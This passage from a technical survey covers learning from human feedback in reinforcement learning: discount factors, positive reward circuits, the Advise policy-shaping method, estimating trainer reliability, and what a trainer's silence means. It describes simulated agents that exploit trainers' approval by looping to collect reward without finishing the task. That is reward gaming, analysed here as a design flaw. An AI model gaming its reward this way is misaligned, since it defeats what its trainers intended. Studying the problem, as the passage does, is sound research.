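The alternative is to keep a high γ and stop the goal from cutting off the reward. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) does this by having the agent treat reaching the goal as a move back to the start, so approval in the next round counts towards the return of actions in the present one. This changes only the agent's calculation, and the trainer still sees a robot that reaches the water and reappears at the beginning.

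In the corridor, the robot now earns +1 for every step of the route, in every round. At γ = 0.99, this gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while pacing still gives about 50. If +1 is the most that any step can earn, no loop can have a higher return than a route on which every step earns it. A general surplus of approval also becomes harmless, because adding a constant to every reward in an endless discounted task doesn't change which policy is best.

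Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 20 to 23 usable trainers at each γ. Success was generally high at all values below 1 and didn't differ significantly between them. The group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, and generous trainers no longer did worse than strict ones. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time people had successfully trained an agent that took the more distant future into account.

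Knox and Stone ran two further tests to measure what is lost with γ = 0. First, they took the robots that had learned to reach the water and started them from ten squares off the best route, some of which the robots might never have visited. Of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares, and robots trained with lower values did so less often. Then they blocked the route two squares below the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. Some of this advantage could come from experience, because robots with a higher γ may have explored more of the maze during training, as Knox and Stone acknowledge for the first test. Still, one would expect an agent that has learned where the water is to be able to get round an obstacle.

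#### Why this doesn't scale easily

VI-TAMER could update every square many times between moves because the task had only 30 squares. In a large task, an agent has to focus its updates on the states it can reach soon, as most practical algorithms do. Knox and Stone built a version that planned only along 40-step paths from the robot's current position. With this version, the median number of moves before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250, and far fewer robots reached it ten times.

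They suspect approval was again responsible. All estimates started at 0, and most feedback was positive, so squares near the robot soon looked better than squares it had never considered. The robot stayed where it was, and the trainer had no chance to approve of anything closer to the water. Higher starting estimates would push the robot to explore, but a robot that tries everything appears to ignore its trainer. On Mountain Car, where the learner had the same limitation, the continuing version beat the ordinary one at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but performance still worsened above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

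In the maze with a pit, trainers of robots with the thorough planner did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. In the episodic version, though, more robots reached the water ten times with the limited planner than with the thorough one. Knox and Stone explain this by saying that a weaker planner is less likely to find loops that accumulate positive reward. A weaker planner can therefore do better at the task when the objective is wrong.

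Discounting also poses a more general problem in tasks that never end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) points out that common algorithms settle on different policies depending on γ, and that they don't maximise average reward unless γ exceeds a critical value. That value varies between problems, and a designer can't work it out beforehand. It is also unclear which γ matches how the trainer judges behaviour. For rewards learned from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that the agent should use the same γ as the person did, but calls this advice speculative because the question has not yet been studied rigorously.

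Knox and Stone recommend γ = 0 for present applications and the continuing form for research into more capable learners. This seems right for anyone who has decided to maximise approval, but it leaves open whether trainers intend their approval to be maximised.

### Incentive or message

A biscuit given to a dog for walking towards the house may work as an incentive, which the dog will act to get again, or as a message that walking towards the house was right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which of these people have in mind by using positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn more reward than punishment. Someone who is setting up incentives should avoid a circuit, or remove it once the learner starts to exploit it, whereas someone who is sending messages has no reason to, because the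 circuit is harmless.

Their task takes place in a yard laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a flower garden that the dog must stay out of. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

Even a perfectly consistent trainer creates a positive circuit here. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each correct action and −1 for each incorrect one, and the dog goes up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left, back to the start. The first three moves are correct, the next two are wrong, and leaving the garden is correct again:

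1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2

At γ = 0.99, repeating this loop for ever is worth about 34, and going straight to the house is worth just under 4. Knox and Stone attribute positive circuits to trainers who approve too much, but this trainer judged every action accurately. The loop is worth more because those judgements are added up.

#### Single actions

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online each gave feedback to 24 virtual dogs, one for every possible combination of tile and move. Each dog made only one move, so it had no history that might affect the feedback. Trainers answered on a slider with five marked points, recorded as −1 (an uncomfortable shock), −0.5 (a scolding), 0 (nothing), 0.5 (praise) and 1 (a few treats).

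A loop with net positive feedback on this scale might not be net positive in the trainer's own view, since a trainer could think that one shock outweighs any number of treats. Ho and colleagues therefore asked trainers whether a dog would prefer various mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by two praises, to no feedback at all. They then looked for loops that would attract a dog with the preferences the trainer had described. By this test, 36 of the 39 trainers had created at least one positive loop. When calculated from the slider values with γ = 0.99, the number was 38. Feedback for the six-move loop through the garden averaged +1.20.

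The answers about mixtures also pose a problem for anyone assigning numbers to feedback. Of the 39 respondents, 25 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and two praises to nothing, and only 7 thought it would prefer nothing. The instructions described the slider as balanced, so the scoldings and praises should have cancelled out. Respondents split 16 to 16 on one shock followed by one treat.

People also used the slider like a set of buttons. Although they could stop anywhere, 79% of responses fell within 0.05 of one of the five marked points, zones that cover only a fifth of the slider. Only 10.5% of responses were near the starting position, so people leaving the slider alone doesn't explain the clustering. This seems to be good evidence that people think of feedback in a few categories, though the labels may have contributed, because they described concrete outcomes and it is hard to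 give a dog something between praise and a treat. A slider with no labels would be a fairer test.

Mixing typical incentives (shocks and treats) with typical messages (scolding and praise) might have confused people. In Experiment 1b, 40 trainers used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used a purely verbal one. On the same test of the trainer's own account, 36 trainers in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created positive circuits.

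#### Two patterns of teaching

Ho and colleagues grouped the trainers in Experiment 1a by the similarity of their feedback and found two large groups. In one, 15 people marked *correct actions*, approving of moves along the route and disapproving of others, including steps back along the path. In the other, 16 people marked *permitted places*, approving whenever the dog stepped onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, and disapproving when it stepped into the garden. The remaining 8 fell into smaller groups. When the researchers asked beforehand what the dog should learn, 11 of the 16 people in the second group had mentioned the house, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain their feedback.

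Neither remedy described above works when trainers use approval to mark permitted places. Suppose they give +1 for every step onto the path or into the house. An agent with γ = 0 sees no difference between a step forward and a step back, since both earn 1. In the continuing version, walking up and down the path earns an average of 1 per step, the same as going to the house repeatedly, and only extra approval at the house would break the tie. An agent that interprets approval as "this action was correct" would also go wrong, because it would learn that stepping back was correct. To learn from these trainers, it would have to consider that the approval might be about the tile.

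#### A dog that improves

Judging 24 unconnected moves is an unusual way to train anything, so in Experiment 2a, 37 trainers taught one dog over eight "game days". The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, though the trainers believed they were teaching it. It moved at random for two days, improved, and was perfect on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the six-move loop through the garden. The trainers judged the dog's ability accurately from day to day. Their approval of correct steps shrank as it improved but stayed positive, and they still gave that loop an average of +0.67.

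Experiment 2b gave 41 trainers a longer run in which the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the trainers gave the loop an average of +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. They still gave correct steps along the path about +0.43 each.

Ho and colleagues count both experiments in favour of the message account, because a trainer who cared about incentives would have made sure the loop lost reward. The evidence from 2b is weaker than that from 2a, since a trainer who uses treats to establish a habit and then withdraws them would also produce fading approval. Under either explanation, the fading is a problem for the continuing remedy, which relies on the correct route earning more than any loop. If approval of a route fades once the dog has mastered it, while the agent still predicts approval for moves it makes less often, a loop can overtake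 the route again.

#### A learner that responds

Experiment 3 tested learners that actually reacted to feedback. Each of its three versions had 180 trainers, divided among six learning algorithms. Four algorithms maximised the return from the trainer's feedback. Of these, two planned a route using the feedback and a map of the yard, and two learned by trial and error. The other two algorithms treated approval as a sign that an action was correct and inferred the trainer's target policy from it. Training lasted ten game days of at most ten moves each, and trainers responded with five buttons instead of a slider.

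All six algorithms learned the task from a simulated trainer that gave feedback as someone who understood incentives would. This trainer gave a large reward for entering the house, punished backward steps and steps into the garden, and gave nothing for progress along the path.

The human trainers didn't teach this way. In the first version, dogs of all six types learned to stay on the path, but only those that read feedback as messages reliably went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs lingered on the path and collected approval. Trainers could see this over several days, yet they gave these dogs just as much approval for correct steps as they gave the dogs that read feedback as messages. The planners, which exploit approval most effectively, received slightly more than the trial-and-error learners and were harder to train.

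The dogs in this version made a random move one time in five, which could have hidden what they had learned. The second version removed the random moves, and the third replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old, Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. The main results were the same in both. People succeeded more often with the learners that treated feedback as messages, and they didn't reduce their approval of correct steps when a learner exploited that approval.

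### How far trainers adapt

In Knox and Stone's maze, however, the balance of approval and disapproval changed with γ. Every trainer gave more approval than disapproval at γ = 0, as did five of eight at γ = 0.7, but most gave more disapproval at 0.99 and 1. Trainers were randomly assigned to agents, so the agents' behaviour must have caused the change. One trainer with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

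People can therefore become less generous than usual when generosity fails. But these trainers may have done so without understanding the agent's incentives. An agent with a high γ wandered more, which gave its trainer more to disapprove of, so the balance could have shifted even if each trainer responded to any given action as before. The change also wasn't enough to solve the problem, since half of the trainers who gave mostly disapproval still left a positive circuit in their robot's model.

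The two sets of results are easier to reconcile because the researchers measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total approval with total disapproval over all actions, while Ho and colleagues tracked the response to correct steps. A trainer who punishes a robot for circling but keeps praising it whenever it heads the right way would produce both results. The punishment removes the incentive to circle only if it outweighs all the praise in the loop, which few people are likely to calculate while a robot moves every 0.8 seconds.

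A positive circuit does not by itself show that the trainer meant to send a message. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create these circuits by mistake, so a trainer may intend an incentive and design it badly. Experiment 3 makes this explanation less likely, because its trainers watched their incentives fail and kept them in place, though they may still have been unable to see why the dog lingered. The designer's decision is the same in both cases, because an agent that adds up this feedback will go wrong whatever the trainer intended.

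Because the dogs were imaginary, the experiments support only limited conclusions about teaching in general. A virtual shock hurts no animal and has no consequences for the person who gives it. Unlike real dogs and children, these learners had no wants apart from the feedback. Ho and colleagues argue that since dogs and children are good at getting rewards, either people teach them very badly or they understand feedback as a message. That inference is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it. They all used the same nine-tile layout, which the researchers designed so that the two accounts would lead to different behaviour. The online sessions were also too short to show what people would learn to do over weeks with the same pupil.

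These limits matter less for software. People who train a program through a screen are much like the participants: they give feedback that takes little effort, to a learner whose motivations are all set by its designer. Ho and colleagues never told participants that the learner was a machine, and people might treat a machine differently. But Knox and Stone's trainers knew they were teaching a simulated robot, and most of them also created positive circuits.

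## Treating approval as a label on the action

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the learners with the highest success rate treated approval as a sign that an action was correct. *Policy shaping*, a family of methods based on the same idea, uses the trainer's responses to choose between actions and never counts them as reward. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced the approach with Advise, an algorithm for agents that also receive a reward from their task.

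Advise treats each response as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the agent has just taken. Labels can be mistaken, so the algorithm needs one setting, C, the probability that a label is correct. C is 1 for a trainer who never makes mistakes and 0.5 for one whose labels are no better than random. Griffith and colleagues did not address delayed responses, which TAMER handles by spreading credit over recent actions.

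### From labels to a probability

Suppose the trainer has labelled an action "right" m times and "wrong" n times in the same state. If the action really is right, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C. The probability of the whole sequence is then

C^m × (1 − C)^n

If the action is wrong, the two probabilities swap places:

(1 − C)^m × C^n

Before any labels arrive, the formula gives the action an even chance of being right. Bayes' rule then divides the first expression by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by C^n × (1 − C)^n leaves only the difference Δ = m − n:

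P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Five approvals and three disapprovals give the same value as two approvals and no disapprovals.

| C | Δ = −2 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
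| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The derivation assumes that C is the same in every state and for both right and wrong actions, and that the trainer's mistakes are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), point out that independence is only an approximation, because someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer with C = 0.8 makes the same misjudgement five times, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.9%.

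Finally, the formula assumes that a label on one action carries no information about the others, so several actions in a state can be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues instead assumed that each state has exactly one right action. Approval of one action then counts against the rest, and each action's probability is proportional to (C/(1 − C))^Δ. For the dog with a rat at the top, if C = 0.8 and the only labels are two approvals for running up, the weights are 16 for up and 1 for each other direction. The probability that up is right is therefore 16/19, or about 0.84. This is lower than the 0.94 from the first formula because up started with a one-in-four chance instead of an even one.

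### Combining the labels with the task's reward

Griffith and colleagues paired Advise with Bayesian Q-learning, which learns from the task's reward and tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of each action's return. Bayesian Q-learning estimates the probability that each action is best by sampling possible returns many times and counting how often that action's is highest. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels and rescales the results to sum to 1.

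Suppose the dog also has a task reward, and its experience so far favours running left:

| Direction | Probability from task reward | Weight from labels | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.2 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| Left | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Down | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Right | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

Multiplying is the correct way to combine two sources if their errors are independent. It also gives more influence to the more informative source. If C is 0.5, every weight from the labels is 1, so the dog follows its own experience. If the dog has learned nothing yet, its four probabilities are equal, so only the labels affect its choice.

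The labels can't create positive circuits, because they never enter the return. In the corridor example, approval of a forward step makes the robot more likely to step forward from that square. It doesn't make the square a better place to return to, so the robot has no reason to step back and earn the approval again. When Griffith and colleagues instead added approval to the reward in one of their test games, any approval value above 1 could send the agent into endless loops. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) attributes policy shaping's better performance to the fact that it leaves the reward function unchanged.

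An agent can still go round in circles if every step in the circle is labelled as good. Some trainers in Ho and colleagues' study would have produced such labels, because they approved of any step onto the path. The agent would then need the task's reward to determine which step to prefer.

### Are the label counts values in disguise?

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels to get Δ "essentially" converts them to values. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is a value only in the sense that it gives the likelihood of an action. They don't use it to compute a return, and it doesn't affect the returns that the reinforcement learning algorithm estimates.

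The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Rewriting the formula in terms of odds gives

ln(P(right)/P(wrong)) = Δ × ln(C/(1 − C))

Every approval therefore adds a fixed number, ln(C/(1 − C)), and every disapproval subtracts it. For C = 0.8 the number is 1.39. In the version with one right action per state, the resemblance to a numeric encoding is closer. Many agents choose an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated return and τ is a constant that controls how much they explore. Multiplying e^(Q/τ) by (C/(1 − C))^Δ is the same as adding τ × Δ × ln(C/(1 − C)) to Q when the agent chooses. Knox and Stone had already succeeded with a method of this form, which adds predicted approval to the estimated return only when choosing an action. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that their own method was most similar in principle to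 Knox and Stone's.

Two differences remain, and they are the ones that matter to a designer. First, the size of the number follows from the trainer's reliability:

| C | Number added per approval |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.915 | 2.38 |

The last row corresponds to the 8.5% error rate that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their dog trainers. A designer can check C by comparing a trainer's labels with actions already known to be right, but no similar measurement shows whether "right" is worth 1 or 100 points of reward. If the designer guesses C instead of measuring it, the resulting number is also a guess.

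Second, the sum runs over repeated labels on the same action in the same state, not over future steps. A hundred approvals make the agent more confident that an action is right, but give it no reason to return and repeat the action. The reviewer is therefore correct that Advise uses numbers, but they measure the agent's belief that an action is right, and the agent never tries to accumulate them.

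Cederborg and colleagues also argue that giving approval that works as reward demands more of the trainer, who would have to keep track of whole sequences of actions. For example, the punishment for an action that causes a problem would have to outweigh all the later rewards for limiting the damage. A trainer who labels actions only has to judge the current one.

### Simulated trainers in Pac-Man and Frogger

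Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The agent received 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing, and lost 1 for every step.

A program simulated the human trainer. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and the program used these marks to label a fraction L of the agent's actions. Each label was correct with probability C. Where a state had several best actions, a 10-point penalty on all but one left a single best action.

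The three rivals were methods of the kind Knox and Stone had compared, and all began by turning each label into a positive or negative number, usually 100. *Reward shaping* added it to the task's reward, *action biasing* added it to the estimated return when choosing, and *control sharing* sometimes let the feedback choose outright. Griffith and colleagues tuned all three for perfect feedback and then kept the same settings throughout. The scores below are for total reward over 300 games, where 0 matches Bayesian Q-learning with no trainer:

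| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| One action in ten, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
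| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The column headings in the original swap the settings for infrequent and unreliable feedback. The arrangement here follows the paper's text and learning curves.)

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when labels were barely better than chance. It then did about as well as an agent with no trainer, while the other three methods did much worse than that agent in Pac-Man. But Advise used the true value of C, and the other methods used settings chosen for a perfect trainer.

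A follow-up on action biasing partly addresses this concern. In Pac-Man, setting the number to 1,000 helped when half the actions got labels that were 80% correct. It made learning much worse when the labels were 55% correct, and the best value was then 0, which means ignoring the trainer. The best value therefore depended on the trainer's reliability, as ln(C/(1 − C)) implies. Griffith and colleagues also tried a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states. Advise still sped up learning with its setting unchanged, while the other methods had almost no effect because the influence of their feedback faded before the agent had learned the game.

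These results are good evidence that Advise uses labels efficiently when they fit its assumptions. The simulated trainer made its mistakes independently and at a constant rate, so the experiments couldn't show whether people's labels also fit those assumptions.

### Human trainers

Cederborg and colleagues tested this with 26 volunteers. Each played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised on one video before evaluating recordings of play on two test boards. They pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action", and the game paused after each move to give them time. Because everyone judged the same recordings, differences in the results had to come from the labels.

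An ordinary Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, using the version of the formula that lets several actions be right. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone. They compared the volunteers with a simulated trainer that knew one winning policy and judged the same moves. The scores are averages over the 1,000 games:

| Trainer | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
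| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected people to do worse than the program, but people did better. The program disapproved of any move that differed from its own winning policy, even if the move was another way to win, while people approved of several good strategies. The comparison therefore shows only that people did better than a program that accepted one strategy. The study also didn't give the same labels to a reward-based learner, so it shows that Advise works with people's labels, but not that it uses them better than a reward-based learner would.

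The volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time on average. Silence leaves Δ unchanged, but Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting it as a "right" label and as a "wrong" one. Counting it as "right" improved the scores, even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may be partly because the recorded play was better than random. Labelling every recorded move "right", with no trainer, also worked better than labelling every move "wrong".

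### States that never repeat

Advise counts labels separately for each state, which works on a small grid. A robot arm whose joints can be at any angle will almost never be in the same state twice, so nearly every Δ would be 0. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the counts with a neural network that takes a state as input and estimates the probability y that each action is right. With this method, called Deep Policy Shaping, labels in one state can inform the agent's choices in similar ones.

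The training loss allows for mistaken labels. If y is the network's estimate of the probability that an action is right, and C is the probability that the trainer labels it correctly, then the probability of a "right" label is yC + (1 − y)(1 − C), and that of a "wrong" label is y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the label the trainer gave. Suppose the network is 99% sure that an action is right and the trainer labels it "wrong". With C = 0.8, that label had a probability of 0.206, so the loss is 1.58. Standard training, which treats every label as correct, would give a loss of 4.61 and change the network much more in response to a label that may be mistaken.

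The method was tested on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. A trained network acted as the trainer and approved any action whose estimated return was within 2.5% of the best. It gave one label every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps, about a thousand in all. The baselines were a deep Q-network (DQN), which learned from the task's reward alone, and DQN-TAMER.

Tuning takes a lot of human time when each trial needs a person, so the reported results are averages over 100 random settings. Deep Policy Shaping's advantage shrank as the labels became less accurate. When the labels were always correct, its total performance during training was 11% higher than DQN-TAMER's and 16% higher than the DQN's, and both differences were statistically significant. When 75% of the labels were correct, it had a small lead that could have been due to chance. At 60%, it was slightly but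 not significantly below the DQN, while DQN-TAMER was significantly worse than the DQN.

The network can also learn the trainer's mistakes, so Wei and colleagues gradually pulled its estimates back towards 0.5, at a rate the designer has to choose. This reintroduces the kind of adjustable fading that Advise had avoided. The method also used the true value of C in every test, which *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (2021) acknowledges isn't available in practice.

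### When C is unknown

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with incorrect estimates of C when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warned that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Later researchers had the agent estimate C as it learned. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) did this for several trainers at once, as did Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. The agent starts with a guess for C and works out how likely each action is to be right, using both the labels and its own experience. It then checks how well the trainer's labels agree with those beliefs, and repeats.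 If the agent is 90% sure of an action that has four "right" labels and one "wrong" one, its next estimate of C for that action is

(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1)/5 = 0.74

Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers with C between 0.2 and 0.9, and the estimates of C converged to the true values. A trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent learned to reverse the first trainer's labels.

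An agent needs the task's own reward to learn whether its trainer is usually right or usually wrong. From labels alone, an agent that starts with even odds can't distinguish a trainer who is right 80% of the time from one who is wrong 80% of the time and has the opposite policy in mind. An agent with no task reward has to assume that its trainer is right more often than not.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also let the agent select, after each episode, the actions whose correctness is most uncertain and request labels for them. They tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent decides when to give insulin and how much. Four simulated trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, provided the labels. For the virtual adult, blood glucose was in the target range 60.6% of the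 time without feedback, 80.4% with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6% with labels on the most uncertain ones. In a separate Pac-Man test, an agent given the true C did better than one that had to estimate it.

A single C also doesn't account for the possibility that a trainer may be surer of some judgements than others. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), Dagenais and David included the adviser's uncertainty in each piece of advice and found that even uncertain advice substantially improved learning.

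Other recent systems have replaced the human trainer and averaged the two policies instead of multiplying them. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used classifiers trained on human annotations to steer agents in text adventure games away from unethical actions. The designer must choose how much weight to give the classifiers, much as with human reward. An average is also less decisive than a product. If the classifiers give zero probability to an action that the agent would take 90% of the time, the agent still takes it 45% of the time under an equal-weight average, but never under a product. In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the adviser and set its weight in each state according to how uncertain its suggestions were. On an eight-by-eight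 grid, their agent succeeded in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 72.3% without the uncertainty estimate, though they used only one random seed.

### Several right actions and lasting mistakes

A designer also has to decide whether more than one action can be right. Suppose up and left are equally good and C is 0.8, but up has five approvals and left has three because the agent tried up more often. If only one action can be right, up gets 16 times the weight of left. If several can be right, the probabilities that up and left are right are 0.999 and 0.985, so the agent treats them as nearly equal.

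In that version, an action with no labels has a probability of 0.5, so approval can never give another action more than twice its weight. Approval therefore does little to steer an agent away from actions the trainer hasn't judged, although disapproval can push an action's weight almost to zero. The one-right-action version learns more from each approval, but this one is safer when there are many good ways to do the task. With continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, many neighbouring actions may be acceptable. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) handles this by using a person's corrections to define a set of desired actions and training the policy towards the whole set.

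A trainer's lasting mistakes are a problem for either version. In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that explores by taking its second-best action once in a thousand times. If a trainer wrongly puts 99% of the weight on that action, the product rule makes the agent take it about 9% of the time, however much experience it has. They avoid this with a learning method whose own policy can become completely certain. The wrong action then has zero probability, which stays zero when multiplied by the advice.

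Labels that were correct when the trainer gave them can also become outdated. Another NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of training a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would guide the agent's exploration and the task's reward would determine its final behavior. Without a task reward, however, Advise would keep counting the early approvals as evidence, and the trainer would need twenty disapprovals to cancel twenty approvals.

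## Deciding what the trainer's silence means

Neither TAMER nor Advise learns anything from an action that gets no response. But silence implies disapproval when a trainer rewards correct actions and never punishes, and approval when a trainer only punishes. An agent that could tell these two kinds of trainer apart could also learn from the actions they ignore.

### Silence as a reward of zero

When silence counts as 0, the agent faces a dilemma raised by Loftin and colleagues: whether to keep the action or try another. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues point out that under standard algorithms, a zero can make an action more or less frequent, depending on the reward the agent currently expects from it. The outcome therefore depends on the agent's history with the action, regardless of why the trainer did nothing.

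Loftin and colleagues built two numeric learners for the dog-and-rat game. Both keep the average reward for each direction at each of the twelve points, start every average at 0, and choose the direction with the highest average. When the trainer is silent, M−0 skips the update, as TAMER does, while M+0 averages in a 0, as COBOT does.

M+0 therefore moves a well-rated action's average back towards zero. A direction whose only feedback is four approvals has an average of 1. If the satisfied trainer then ignores the next sixteen runs, the average falls to 4/20 = 0.2, the same as for a direction with three approvals and two disapprovals.

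Silence can also lead the dog to repeat a wrong action. Suppose each of the four directions has had one disapproval, one of them by mistake, so that all four average −1. The dog runs left again, and the trainer withholds approval because left is wrong. Left now averages −0.5, the highest of the four, so the dog keeps running left, and every further silence moves the average closer to 0. The four directions would have stayed tied under M−0.

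Changing the number assigned to silence doesn't solve the problem. If a trainer only punishes, silence should count in an action's favour, so a designer might give it a reward of +0.5. But Loftin and colleagues note that the value of an action the agent had already identified as right would drift down towards that of silence as the trainer stopped responding, and the agent might eventually switch to another. They did not test this version.

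### Four feedback strategies

Loftin and colleagues sorted trainers into four *feedback strategies* by whether they responded to more or less than half of correct actions, and to more or less than half of incorrect ones. The table shows how many training sessions fell under each strategy in their two volunteer studies and in three later studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks.

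| Strategy | Correct actions usually get | Incorrect actions usually get | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | approval | disapproval | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | approval | silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | silence | disapproval | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | silence | silence | 3 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteer sessions were reward-focused, compared with about 11% of those on Mechanical Turk. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. The volunteers came from a university game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to positive reinforcement. Dog trainers commonly give many treats and few punishments, because rewards have fewer unwanted side effects, and Loftin and colleagues wanted to know whether people would do the same with a virtual dog. In the first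 volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. In the second, only four participants had no such experience, and 62 of the 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy.

The Mechanical Turk workers earned 25 cents, plus another 25 if their agent reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. But the size of the bonus seems to have mattered little, since 88% of sessions with the virtual dog were balanced when the bonus was 75 cents and 85% when it was 25. Replacing the dog with a robot didn't significantly change the mix of strategies. When the dog cried out when punished, 24% of sessions were reward-focused at either bonus, compared with 14% and 10% when it made no sound. The trainers may have felt sympathy for the dog, but the researchers found no significant differences between these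 conditions.

The task can change the mix of training strategies far more than the agent's appearance does. Peng and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers teach a virtual dog to carry out commands in a simulated home, such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. Of the 307 training sessions, 249 were inactive, 42 punishment-focused, 11 reward-focused and 5 balanced. The dog needed many steps to carry out a command and often took the right ones unprompted, so people tended to let it continue and step in when it made a mistake. It still learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks.

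A designer therefore can't build in one fixed meaning for silence. Among the volunteers, silence usually followed a wrong action. In the simulated home, trainers normally stayed silent whether the action was right or wrong, and the few with a clear pattern mostly used silence for right actions.

### One silence, three trainers

The model that Loftin and colleagues use to interpret silence has two stages. The trainer first judges whether the action matches the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε, the error rate. The trainer then decides whether to respond. After an action they judged correct, they stay silent with probability μ⁺, and otherwise approve. After an action they judged incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ⁻, and otherwise disapprove. The two μ values together describe the feedback strategy. Multiplying out the stages gives the probability of each response:

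| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Disapproval | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

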